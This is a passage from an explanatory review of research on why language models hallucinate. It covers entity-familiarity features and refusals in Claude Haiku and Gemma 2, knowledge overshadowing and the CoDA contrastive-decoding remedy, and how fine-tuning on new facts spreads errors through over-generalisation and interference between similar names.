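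Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about how much self-knowledge this involves, since Haiku may simply be making a plausible guess from the name about what it is likely to know. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), describes a "misfire" that can occur when Claude recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. The Karpathy example doesn't quite fit that description, because the choice of paper suggests that Haiku had his field right.

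The interventions are good evidence that the "known" features can affect whether Haiku declines. They are weaker evidence about how Haiku learned to rely on familiarity, because Lindsey and colleagues did not vary how often a name appeared in its training data. Their explanation also assumes that Haiku could not name a real paper by Karpathy. If a reworded question had produced one, the error would count as a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' test, and the fact would not have been missing.

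There are also few examples. The error about Karpathy is the only error that arose without intervention, and the published examples are ones where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found similar features with a more systematic method in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They mainly studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, and reproduced the findings in Llama 3.1 8B. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

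They then scored every feature by

s = (share of known items on which it is active) − (share of unknown items on which it is active)

and looked for features that scored well on all four types of item. For unknown items they reversed the subtraction. The best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", on the film title "20 Angry Men" and on a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", none of which exists.

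To steer the model, they added the feature's direction d to its internal state x, the list of numbers it holds at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the instruction:

new x = x + αd

They set α so that the addition was about twice the size of the state. On 100 questions about unknown items, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model decline almost every time. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, though, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

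Ferrando and colleagues found these features with tools trained on Gemma before its chat training, but the features also affected the chat version. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning repurposed an existing mechanism for recognising names. This fits the pickleball example, where Haiku guessed in plain text and declined in a chat.

### Whether the models use these features

An addition twice the size of the model's own state may change its behaviour in ways the feature never does at normal strength. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this on the same two features in Gemma 2. They reproduced the steering result, raising abstention on unknown items from 33% to 79%. But when they set the "unknown" feature near the top of its natural range, at the name's last token only, abstention rose by just 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. When they set it at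 the same token to the much higher value that steering reaches, abstention rose by 12 points.

They also compared 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown item. Gemma declined the unknown ones 28 percentage points more often. If the "unknown" feature were responsible, copying its value from the unknown question to the known one should close most of this gap. Doing so closed about 12% of it, or roughly three points, and copying the "known" feature closed 5%. Copying in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the gap, respectively. None of these effects was clearly different from zero.

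This is a strong objection to the idea that one feature decides whether Gemma declines. The same doubt applies to Haiku, which Che and Li did not test, because Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups of features there by unnaturally large amounts. In Llama 3.1 8B, Che and Li had more success with a broader measure, the average difference between the model's internal states for known and unknown items. Copying this difference into questions about known items reproduced 89% of the gap, but removing it from questions about unknown items eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the model compensate.

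In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) also found that a model can recognise whether a name is familiar without acting on it. They asked Gemma 2 about places such as Norlandia, which does not exist. A simple classifier reading the model's internal state could tell real items from invented ones perfectly. But adding the direction that separated the two groups made Gemma invent more answers, not fewer. The signal that a name was unfamiliar evidently did not control the reply.

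### Models that answer by default

Models in other families can also tell familiar names from invented ones, but they don't always decline to answer when a name is invented. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. A classifier using their internal activity separated famous from invented names almost perfectly at every size. Yet in 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about invented people, the models declined twice and hedged once.

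The models recognised the famous athletes' names much more reliably than they gave correct facts about them. Under a lenient marking scheme, the smallest model answered correctly about 6 of 42 and the largest about 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added invented achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. These results are better evidence than a single question about Karpathy that a model can recognise a name long before it can give correct facts about the person.

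Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. The model answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All 147 were about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year, which may have prompted the refusals. Kazei found no distinct feature for invented answers, which looked like the model's ordinary attempt to answer with a fact missing. This model seems to answer by default and decline only when something triggers it.

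Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, reached a similar picture with ten open models from five families and questions that cannot be answered, for example because a necessary document is missing. Just before the first word of a reply, they measured

Δ = (score of the likeliest token that starts an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention)

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. In one example from Qwen 3.5 4B, Δ was 3.25, making the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). On average, Δ was zero or above for 27% of the unanswerable questions. The parts of the model that raise Δ mostly act in earlier layers, while those that lower it act later and are often too weak to make Δ negative.

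Haiku's default of declining therefore probably comes from how Anthropic fine-tuned it, and other models may not share it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise a specific person behind 14% to 20% of made-up names. This result doesn't show whether features like Haiku's cause the false recognition.

### Checking the fact instead of the name

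One possible remedy is to measure how familiar a name is to the model and have it decline when familiarity is low. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that this makes the model decline more often on little-known people and places, even though they are real. The remedy would also fail on the Karpathy question, where the model recognises the name but lacks the fact.

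A better check would look for signs that the model can recall the particular fact. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal states differ before correct and incorrect recall. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. Brzezinka's results were less consistent, with some measures doing well on one model and poorly on another. None of the measures separated right from wrong answers about famous athletes as reliably as the models' internal activity separated famous from invented names.

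Nguyen and colleagues tried a more direct remedy. They trained a small classifier on the parts of the model that influence Δ and let it decide when to abstain. It decided correctly 81% of the time, 12 points better than the models' own preference, and declined 13% of answerable questions instead of 32%. The classifier learned to separate questions that have an answer from those that don't. The test did not cover errors like Haiku's, because Karpathy has written papers and the question Haiku got wrong therefore has an answer.

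## Common facts that override a rarer condition in the question

Asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the chatbot Qwen-Chat answered "Yoshua Bengio". Bengio is one of the best-known people in the field, but he is Canadian. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give this as an example of knowledge overshadowing, because the frequent association with "machine learning" suppresses the rarer condition "African". (This team, led by Yuji Zhang, is not the one that wrote the survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*.)

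A model can make this error even when it has all the relevant facts. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* that a GPT-3.5 model, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, included Bengio even though its answer mentioned that he is not female.

### Measuring the effect

Suppose a question contains two conditions, A and B, such as "machine learning researcher" and "African". A overshadows B if the model's probabilities for the possible answers y are about the same with B as without it:

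p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

Deleting "African" from the question would then hardly change the answer.

To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues use pairs of statements that share most of their wording. "Happy New" leads to "Year", for example, and the less common "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". A model that applies the common pattern to both will write "Happy Groundhog Year". The relative hallucination rate is

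R = HR / RR

where RR is how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompt, which is correct, and HR is how often it gives that same answer to the rare prompt, which is wrong. If it writes "Year" after 90% of the common prompts and 45% of the rare ones, R is 50%. Dividing by RR allows for models that have not learned the common fact well and so have little to misapply. R leaves out every other kind of wrong answer, such as "Happy Groundhog Morning".

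### Counts from OLMo's training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check which facts are common in it, but OLMo's developers published its training text, called Dolma. Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter OLMo questions with two conditions and counted how often the common and rare versions of the condition appear in Dolma.

| Question | Answers that break a condition | Mentions in Dolma (common : rare) |
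|---|---|---|
| Outstanding female AI scientists | Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio | 431 : 0 |
| Outstanding male nurses | A footballer, a woman | 112,177 : 5,124 |
| Famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 : 4,045 |
| Who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity? | Albert Einstein | 11,365 : 7,265 |

The common version is more frequent in every row, but these are a few hand-picked questions and the counts are crude. The zero in the first row can't mean that Dolma never mentions a woman in AI, since OLMo's answer also included Fei-Fei Li. In the last row, the common version is only 1.6 times as frequent as the rare one, which seems a small difference to have caused the error. A better test would have to control how often each version appears in the training data.

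### Training on true statements only

In the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. For example, five common statements could be "k r m t a → Z", "k r m t b → Z" and so on, and one rare statement could be "k r m t q → W". The model has to learn that "q" changes the answer. Every statement is true by construction, so a model that answers "Z" to the rare prompt cannot have copied the error from its training data.

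The ratio of common to rare statements ranged from 2:1 to 100:1, and R rose steadily with it. Each set contains one rare statement whatever the ratio, so that statement appears equally often in each pass through the data, and only the number of competing statements changes. This is good evidence that the competing statements override the rare fact, and that its rarity alone does not explain the error.

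The 2024 paper had already found the same trend by fine-tuning existing models on random statements. R rose from 78.5% at 10:1 to 100% at 100:1 in Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and from 46.6% to 95.8% in Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model.

### Times, places, gender and negation

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on ordinary sentences. They used invented facts, so that the models could not know the answers from pretraining. In one example, the model learns that a certain Rickard Macleod conducted groundbreaking research in psychology in 2028. These are the relative hallucination rates for Llama-2-7B:

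| Task | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did this event happen? | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Where did this event happen? | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| What is this person's gender? | 57.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 68.2% |
| Questions with "not" | 72.7% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The four other models they tested showed the same rise on event times and places, though from different starting points. Pythia-410M rose from 16.5% to 26.3% on event times.

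Negation produced the most errors. In the training data, the answer to "who is a renowned physicist until 20?" is Karen Thompson, and with "is not" the answer is Jessica Hernandez. The model tends to answer "Karen Thompson" to both. A GPT-3.5 model made a similar error without any special training. Asked who did not receive the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering the law of the photoelectric effect, it replied that Einstein did not receive it, then added that he won the prize for explaining that effect.

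Unlike the Bengio question, these tasks contain exceptions that the model can only memorise. In a published sample from the place task, five unrelated events happened in "Dubai" and a sixth, a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London, happened in "Istanbul". Nothing in the sixth description points to Istanbul. In the Bengio question, the word "African" has a meaning that should narrow the answer even if the model has never seen the exact question. The experiments show that a common answer can override a memorised exception, but they are weaker evidence about conditions that the model could understand.

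The datasets are also small. The 2025 version has ten sets of statements per task at each ratio, which means ten rare statements.

### The log-linear law

From the models trained on random tokens, Zhang and colleagues derive three formulas:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

P is the ratio of common to rare statements, L is the relative length explained below, and S is the number of model parameters. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, every doubling of P adds the same number of percentage points to R.

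The event-time results in the table above follow this pattern fairly well. The best-fitting line rises by about 25 points for each tenfold increase in P, or 7 points per doubling, and comes within 3 points of all four measurements. The line would reach 100% at a ratio of about 2,000:1, and ratios in real text can be far higher, so the actual trend has to flatten out somewhere.

Relative length compares the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes it:

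L = (length of shared part + length of distinguishing part) / length of distinguishing part

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part, "singer", is one token and the shared part, "A famous … in North Korea is", is six, so L is (6 + 1)/1 = 7. In the paper's illustration, a 7-billion-parameter model correctly answers "Hyon Song-wol". When the question also describes North Korea as a country with a unique political system and limited global interaction, L rises to about 18 and the model answers "Kim Jong Un" instead.

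To test the law, Zhang and colleagues used the formulas fitted on random tokens to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true value, so for a true rate of 50%, a typical prediction would be about 46% or 54%. This is impressive given how different the data are. However, the researchers set the ratios and lengths themselves in both kinds of text. They concede that nobody can yet measure the popularity of real-world knowledge precisely, so nobody can use the law to predict how often a commercial chatbot will make this error.

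The formulas are also separate. The researchers varied one quantity at a time and held the other two constant, so the law does not specify what happens when the question is longer and the fact is also more popular.

### A dead cat in Schrödinger's box

Because Zhang and colleagues could not change the training data or size of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, they varied the length of the question. They used Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat shares a sealed box with a radioactive atom that has an even chance of triggering its death, but in their version the cat is dead from the start. GPT-4o answered 0% when they asked in one sentence how likely the cat was to be alive when the box was opened. It answered 50% when they listed the contents of the box one by one, starting with "a dead cat" and continuing with something radioactive.

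The longer question has a higher L, because "dead" is still one word among many more. But the list also makes the question look much more like the famous puzzle, whose usual answer is 50%, so we can't use this example to separate the effect of length from that of resemblance. It is also a single case from an old model. A later section covers larger tests of frontier models on questions with conflicting cues.

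### Is this over-generalisation?

Zhang and colleagues call overshadowing a case of over-generalisation because the model learns a pattern from the common statements ("after *k r m t*, write Z") and extends it to the exception. Their account fits the definition well. They also chose the pattern in advance and showed that errors rise with its frequency.

They further argue that whatever makes a model generalise better also makes it overshadow more, citing two experimental results. First, R rises and falls with a measure of how closely the parameter updates from different training examples align in direction, and close alignment usually goes with good generalisation. Second, R rises when they strengthen weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters small so that a model learns broad patterns. But weight decay also makes it harder to memorise an exception, which alone could raise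 R.

The theoretical argument is weaker. It uses a standard type of bound from learning theory, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

error on new common statements ≲ training error + 2μ × complexity + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of common statements, "complexity" measures how easily this type of model can fit random noise, and μ is a factor that shrinks as the shared part of the prompt gets longer. With δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.39 for ten common statements and 0.12 for a hundred. The bound gets tighter as popularity and length increase, which also raises R.

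However, every term in the bound concerns the common statements. A model that had learned all the common statements and all the exceptions would satisfy the bound without any overshadowing. Explaining the errors would require a second result showing that a model gets worse on rare statements as it gets better on common ones. Neither paper proves this, so the match between the bound and the law is suggestive at best.

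### Replications and the effect of model size

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, repeated the random-token experiment with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and measured R after every pass through the data. They confirmed that overshadowing occurs. R often climbed to nearly 100% early in training but then fell back to 0%.

Their explanation is that the model over-generalises because it has not finished learning the exceptions. Early in training, common statements cause most of the total loss, so most adjustments improve the model's predictions for them. Once the model has learned these, rare statements account for a growing share of the remaining loss, and the adjustments begin to improve its predictions for those instead.

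R took longer to fall when the dataset was larger and contained more exceptions. Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that this is why common facts still overshadow rarer ones in large pretrained models, since training ends before the models have learned every rare fact. Their own models recovered through repeated training on the same small dataset, but a model trained on trillions of tokens cannot repeat most of its text that many times.

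The replication complicates the third formula, under which larger models overshadow more. Zhang and colleagues support this finding with earlier research in which larger models did worse at giving a famous quotation an unusual ending. They suggest that large models compress information more efficiently and absorb rare facts into common ones. In the replication, larger models started overshadowing earlier but also recovered faster, so whether they look worse depends on when they are measured.

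The original evidence on size is thin as well. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the models came from several families with different pretraining. The Pythia family allows a cleaner comparison, and there the 2024 results are almost flat:

| Pythia model | R at 10:1 | R at 100:1 | Average over four ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410 million | 57.4% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
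| 1 billion | 38.9% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4 billion | 66.3% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
| 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

A difference in training could also matter. In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers updated the parameters of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-J-6B after every example, but those of the smaller models only after every 16. Over the same 40 passes through the data, the larger models therefore received 16 times as many updates.

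Research on rare knowledge mostly finds that larger models do better. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on Dolma, with small artificial tasks mixed in at controlled frequencies. In one task, the model had to work out the hidden order of 100 tokens from examples that compared two at a time. Only the larger models learned the rarest versions. In a small model, the adjustments for common text kept undoing what it had just learned about the rare task, so it had to start again at each new example. Common and rare material compete here, as in the overshadowing papers, but extra size helps the model learn the rare material. However, the tasks had no common counterpart with almost the same wording, so the experiment does not test overshadowing directly.

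Larger models also recall less-cited papers. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for references on 24 topics and checked 8,913 of the references they gave. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. The smallest models were the most likely to repeat a common pattern across their references. Qwen3 8B used the surname "Smith" for a first author in all 24 topics, and eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book with different years.

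The gap between common and rare subjects remained even in large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 for references on climate change but 0.43 for references on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues did not control the models' training data, so they cannot show that how often a subject appeared in it caused the difference. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier study that found the same trend with size in the BLOOM family, where accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size.

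The finding about popularity is therefore much better supported than the one about size. There is no good reason to expect today's largest models to let common facts override rarer conditions more than small models do.

### Contrastive decoding

If a model's answer barely depends on the word "singer", one remedy is to amplify whatever small effect the word has. Contrastive decoding does this by running the model on the full input and on a weakened input, then subtracting the second set of predictions from the first. Zhang and colleagues call their version CoDA, for "Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge", and it needs no extra training.

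CoDA first has to find the overshadowed word. It masks the words of the question one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each. The signs it looks for are candidate answers that become more likely once a word is gone, and candidates that are plausible only while the word is there. Once it has settled on a word, it scores each candidate y by

score(y) = ln p(y | full question) − ln p(y | question with the word masked)

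and picks the highest score. It considers only candidates with at least 1% of the probability of the likeliest one. A slightly different formula covers candidates that drop off the list of plausible answers when the word is masked.

Here is how this works for the North Korean singer, with invented probabilities and each name treated as one token:

| Candidate | Full question | "Singer" masked | Score |
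|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | 0.50 | 0.70 | −0.34 |
| Kim Il Sung | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.41 |
| Hyon Song-wol | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Mozart | 0.001 | 0.00001 | Excluded (would be 4.61) |

Greedy decoding picks Kim Jong Un, who has the highest probability. CoDA picks Hyon Song-wol, because the word "singer" makes her ten times as likely. The 1% rule is necessary to exclude absurd answers such as Mozart, in the last row. "Singer" makes him a hundred times as likely, but his probability of 0.001 is below the cut-off of 0.005.

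Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on their own tasks and on two existing datasets. MemoTrap includes requests to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "actions speak louder than thoughts". In NQ-Swap, the model is supposed to follow a passage whose correct answer has been replaced with another name. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

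| Test | Greedy decoding | With a reasoning chain | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | 28.8% | 30.1% | 41.9% |
| NQ-Swap | 8.5% | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| Overshadowing, event times | 41.4% | 40.4% | 65.0% |
| Overshadowing, random tokens | 20.8% | Not tested | 46.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 13.1, 18.3 and 27.9 percentage points are each the best result on one dataset. The largest is Mistral-7B's improvement from 21.6% to 49.5% on random tokens. Other gains were smaller, such as 5.5 points for Llama on MemoTrap's questions about the history of science. CoDA beat the other methods compared on every test, but in three of the four rows above, the model still gets more than half of the answers wrong.

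A simpler remedy is to state the rare condition twice. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2024, but it sometimes helped only slightly and sometimes made the errors more frequent. Their earlier form of contrastive decoding reduced hallucination rates by a relative 11.2% to 39.4%.

CoDA also has drawbacks. It needs access to the model's token probabilities and an extra prediction for every word it masks. The subtraction can also penalise a common answer that is correct. CoDA lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on two general tests, from 75.6% to 73.8% on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and from 42.7% to 41.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Accuracy rose slightly on three others. Some vision-language systems use the same subtraction with a weakened image in place of a weakened question.

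Developers who control the training data can address this more directly by adding more examples of the rare case. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that this may be a cheaper way to teach a rare task than building a larger model.

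## New facts in fine-tuning that change answers about other things

In the overshadowing experiments, models gave wrong answers about facts that were in their training data. Fine-tuning can also change a model's answers about things the new data barely mention or leave out. In one experiment, models learned where a hundred people live and what a few of them do, then filled in what the others do. In another, models learned the locations of invented cities and began to make mistakes about real ones.

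Out-of-context reasoning is when a model connects facts from its training that do not appear in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). The connections can be broad. In one later study, a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave as if it came from the 19th century in general.

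### Raul in Paris

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that one mechanism produces both sensible inferences and hallucinations when a model is fine-tuned on new facts. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on the facts that Alice lives in Paris, Alice speaks French and Raul lives in Paris. If it then answers that Raul speaks French, it has made a sensible inference. If the second fact is instead that Alice codes in Java, the same step leads the model to answer that Raul codes in Java, which is a poor guess.

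The researchers use Raul only as an illustration. The experiment used 100 invented names and five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each test, the researchers divided the names into five groups of 20 and gave each group one pair of facts, such as a city and a language. For that pair, the training data stated the city for all 100 people but the language for only four in each group. The researchers then tested the models on the languages of the other 80.

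They did this with five kinds of pairing. One matched cities with their real languages. Another mismatched the same cities and languages, so that Paris went with Mandarin. The other three arbitrarily paired country of birth with programming language, profession with disliked colour, and sport with type of music.

The score is the mean rank of the answer that follows the pattern. For each test person, the model's probabilities rank the five cities and five languages, with the most probable at rank 0. If the answer that follows the pattern comes first for three people and third for a fourth, the mean rank is (0 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0.5. Random ordering would give 4.5 on average. A fairer baseline is 2.0, the expected score of a model that had learned only that the answer must be a language and guessed among the five.

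| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and code | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.04 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.61 |

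The models extended the arbitrary pairings to new people. Of the 20 results for invented pairings, 17 are better than 2.0. Gemma scored 0.19 for programming languages. Every miss adds at least 1 to the total, so Gemma put the expected answer first for at least 81% of the test people.

They did so less readily than with real languages, though. Every model scored close to perfect on the real pairing, while OLMo's 1.84 for colours is barely better than guessing. Huang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the real pairing is easier because it agrees with what the models learned in pretraining. That would also explain why the models did worst on average with the mismatched languages. The figures somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model and pairing and reported the one with the best test result.

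A repeat of the experiment used 500 real names and assigned each person one of ten birthplaces and the sport that went with it. This time, the training data included both facts for half the people in each group. There were 20 candidates, and guessing among the ten sports would score 4.5 on average. The models scored between 0.68 and 3.30, although Llama's result varied greatly from run to run.

### Why training links the two facts

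Huang, Zhu and colleagues explain the result with a much simpler model, a single attention layer. Its score for an answer a, given a person s and a relation r such as "codes in", is

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r)

where W is a table of learned numbers. In a real language model, W is the product of two smaller tables, the output matrix and the value matrix, and training adjusts each separately. Theorists often replace the two with a single combined matrix because it can represent exactly the same functions. It turns out to learn differently.

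Many settings of W fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent favours some of them. With a single matrix, it favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). With two matrices, it favours a small nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which is low when a few patterns, repeated across rows and columns, account for the whole table.

A simplified example shows the difference. Training has fixed three entries of this table, and x is free because the data never state what Raul codes in:

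| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Java | 1 | x |

The Frobenius norm is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so the single matrix learns nothing about Raul and Java. The nuclear norm is 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1, because Raul's column is then a copy of Alice's. Training with two matrices therefore pushes x towards 1. The calculation is the same if the bottom row is "French".

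For the full one-layer model, Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the answer that follows the pattern beats every other answer by a margin of at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

where m_train is the number of people per group with both facts in the training data and m_test the number with only one. Training statements have a margin of at least 1 on the same scale. With 4 and 16 people, as in the main experiment, the bound is √(4/16) = 0.5. It is above zero as soon as one person in each group has both facts, which fits how few examples the large models needed. With the single matrix, the margin over other answers of the same type is exactly zero.

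They also trained both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving both facts for one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with two matrices could fill in the missing facts. The theory covers one layer and mostly assumes fixed attention, so it shows that a very simple network can behave this way, but not whether the five large models do so for the same reason.

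### Is "Raul codes in Java" a hallucination?

It is doubtful whether the answer should be called a hallucination, because it is neither clearly false nor unsupported. Most of the people in this experiment are invented, so no fact about them contradicts the answer. The fine-tuning data also support it strongly, because the pattern held without exception. If programming language had nothing to do with country and all five languages were equally common, the chance that four people from one country all shared a language would be 1 in 125. The chance of this happening in all five groups would be about 1 in 30 billion, so a statistician who saw only these data would conclude that there was a rule.

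Background knowledge counts against the inference, because pretraining text contains plenty of evidence that people in the same country program in different languages. A careful reader would be suspicious of the new pattern. In that sense the models over-generalised, by giving 20 new examples more weight than all their pretraining text. But the mean rank only compares ten candidates with one another. It does not show whether a model would state the answer confidently in a conversation or say that it doesn't know.

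A better test would include exceptions, such as one in four Brazilians using another language, and check whether the models' probabilities reflected them. The result is still a useful warning for anyone fine-tuning a model on a small dataset. If every Berlin employee in a company's training examples happens to work in sales, the model may predict that the next Berlin employee does too. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that correlations in pretraining data can have a similar effect.

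### Errors about facts the model already knew

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it answer wrongly about unrelated facts it knew before. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) showed this with trivia-style questions. Models were slow to learn facts they had not seen in pretraining, and as they learned them, their errors on other questions rose linearly. Stopping training early helped, as did removing the unknown facts or changing their answers to "I don't know". Because the errors spread even to unrelated kinds of question, Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had learned to give answers that weren't based on what it knew.

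Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested that conclusion in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They asked a small Qwen model each question 20 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did, and left out the rest. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book, and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

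Accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, once the model had learned the question format. As the model began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78%. When the researchers trained it on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points below the same models trained only on known facts. Accuracy fell further on facts that the small model had known less reliably, from about 64% to 43%.

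Kaplan and colleagues call these errors both hallucinations and forgetting. "Forgetting" may be too strong, because they accept that the fact could still be in the model but harder to recall. If so, the model might answer a reworded question correctly, and the error would then be a semantic illusion under Kim and colleagues' test.

### Three explanations

Kaplan and colleagues compared three possible causes.

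| Explanation | How the errors arise | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Training rewards an answer to every question, including those the model knows nothing about | Any unknown fact does similar damage |
| Capacity | The model has limited room, and new facts push out old ones | Damage is widespread and grows with the number of new facts |
| Interference | Learning about one name also changes the model's internal states for similar names | Damage is greatest when new names resemble old ones |

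To tell these apart, they taught the model which countries many invented places were in. In one version, the names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, each place had a random identifier such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and the countries were the same in both. The model learned all the new facts in both versions, with sets ranging from a thousand to a million facts.

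Fine-tuning on a million places with names resembling those of real places lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with about 4 points for a million random identifiers. Replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so the drop depends on similarity between the place names rather than between the answers.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal states for each kind of name were to those for real cities, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Then they taught the model 10,000 places with each kind of name.

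| New names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the researchers controlled the resemblance and errors rose with each increase in it. A simple capacity limit cannot explain why a million identifiers did so little harm, and a general habit of guessing does not explain this well either. However, a model can easily tell "Loc_fcfb46ee" from a city, so it might have learned a narrower habit of guessing whenever a question names something that looks like a place. That habit would also cause fewer errors as the names became less place-like.

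Interference fits the idea of over-generalisation less closely than the Raul experiment does. The researchers assigned the countries at random, so there was no rule to extend. Instead, the adjustment meant for Bergadena also shifts the model's answer about Milan. The 39-point fall includes every wrong answer about a real place, whether or not that answer matches the country assigned to a similar invented name.

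### How one name disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues describe the model as a memory that stores each fact under a key, the internal state that the name produces. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of "Greece" for Milan by

change = η × (effect on "Greece") × (overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

where η is the learning rate. The overlap is large for two city-like names and small for a city and an identifier. A single step does little, but the disturbances accumulate, and a fact is lost when a wrong country's score overtakes the right one. In their formula, the risk grows with

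S = (number of new facts) × (average squared overlap)

and is lower for facts the model was surer of to begin with. This matches the order of the four rows in the table above.

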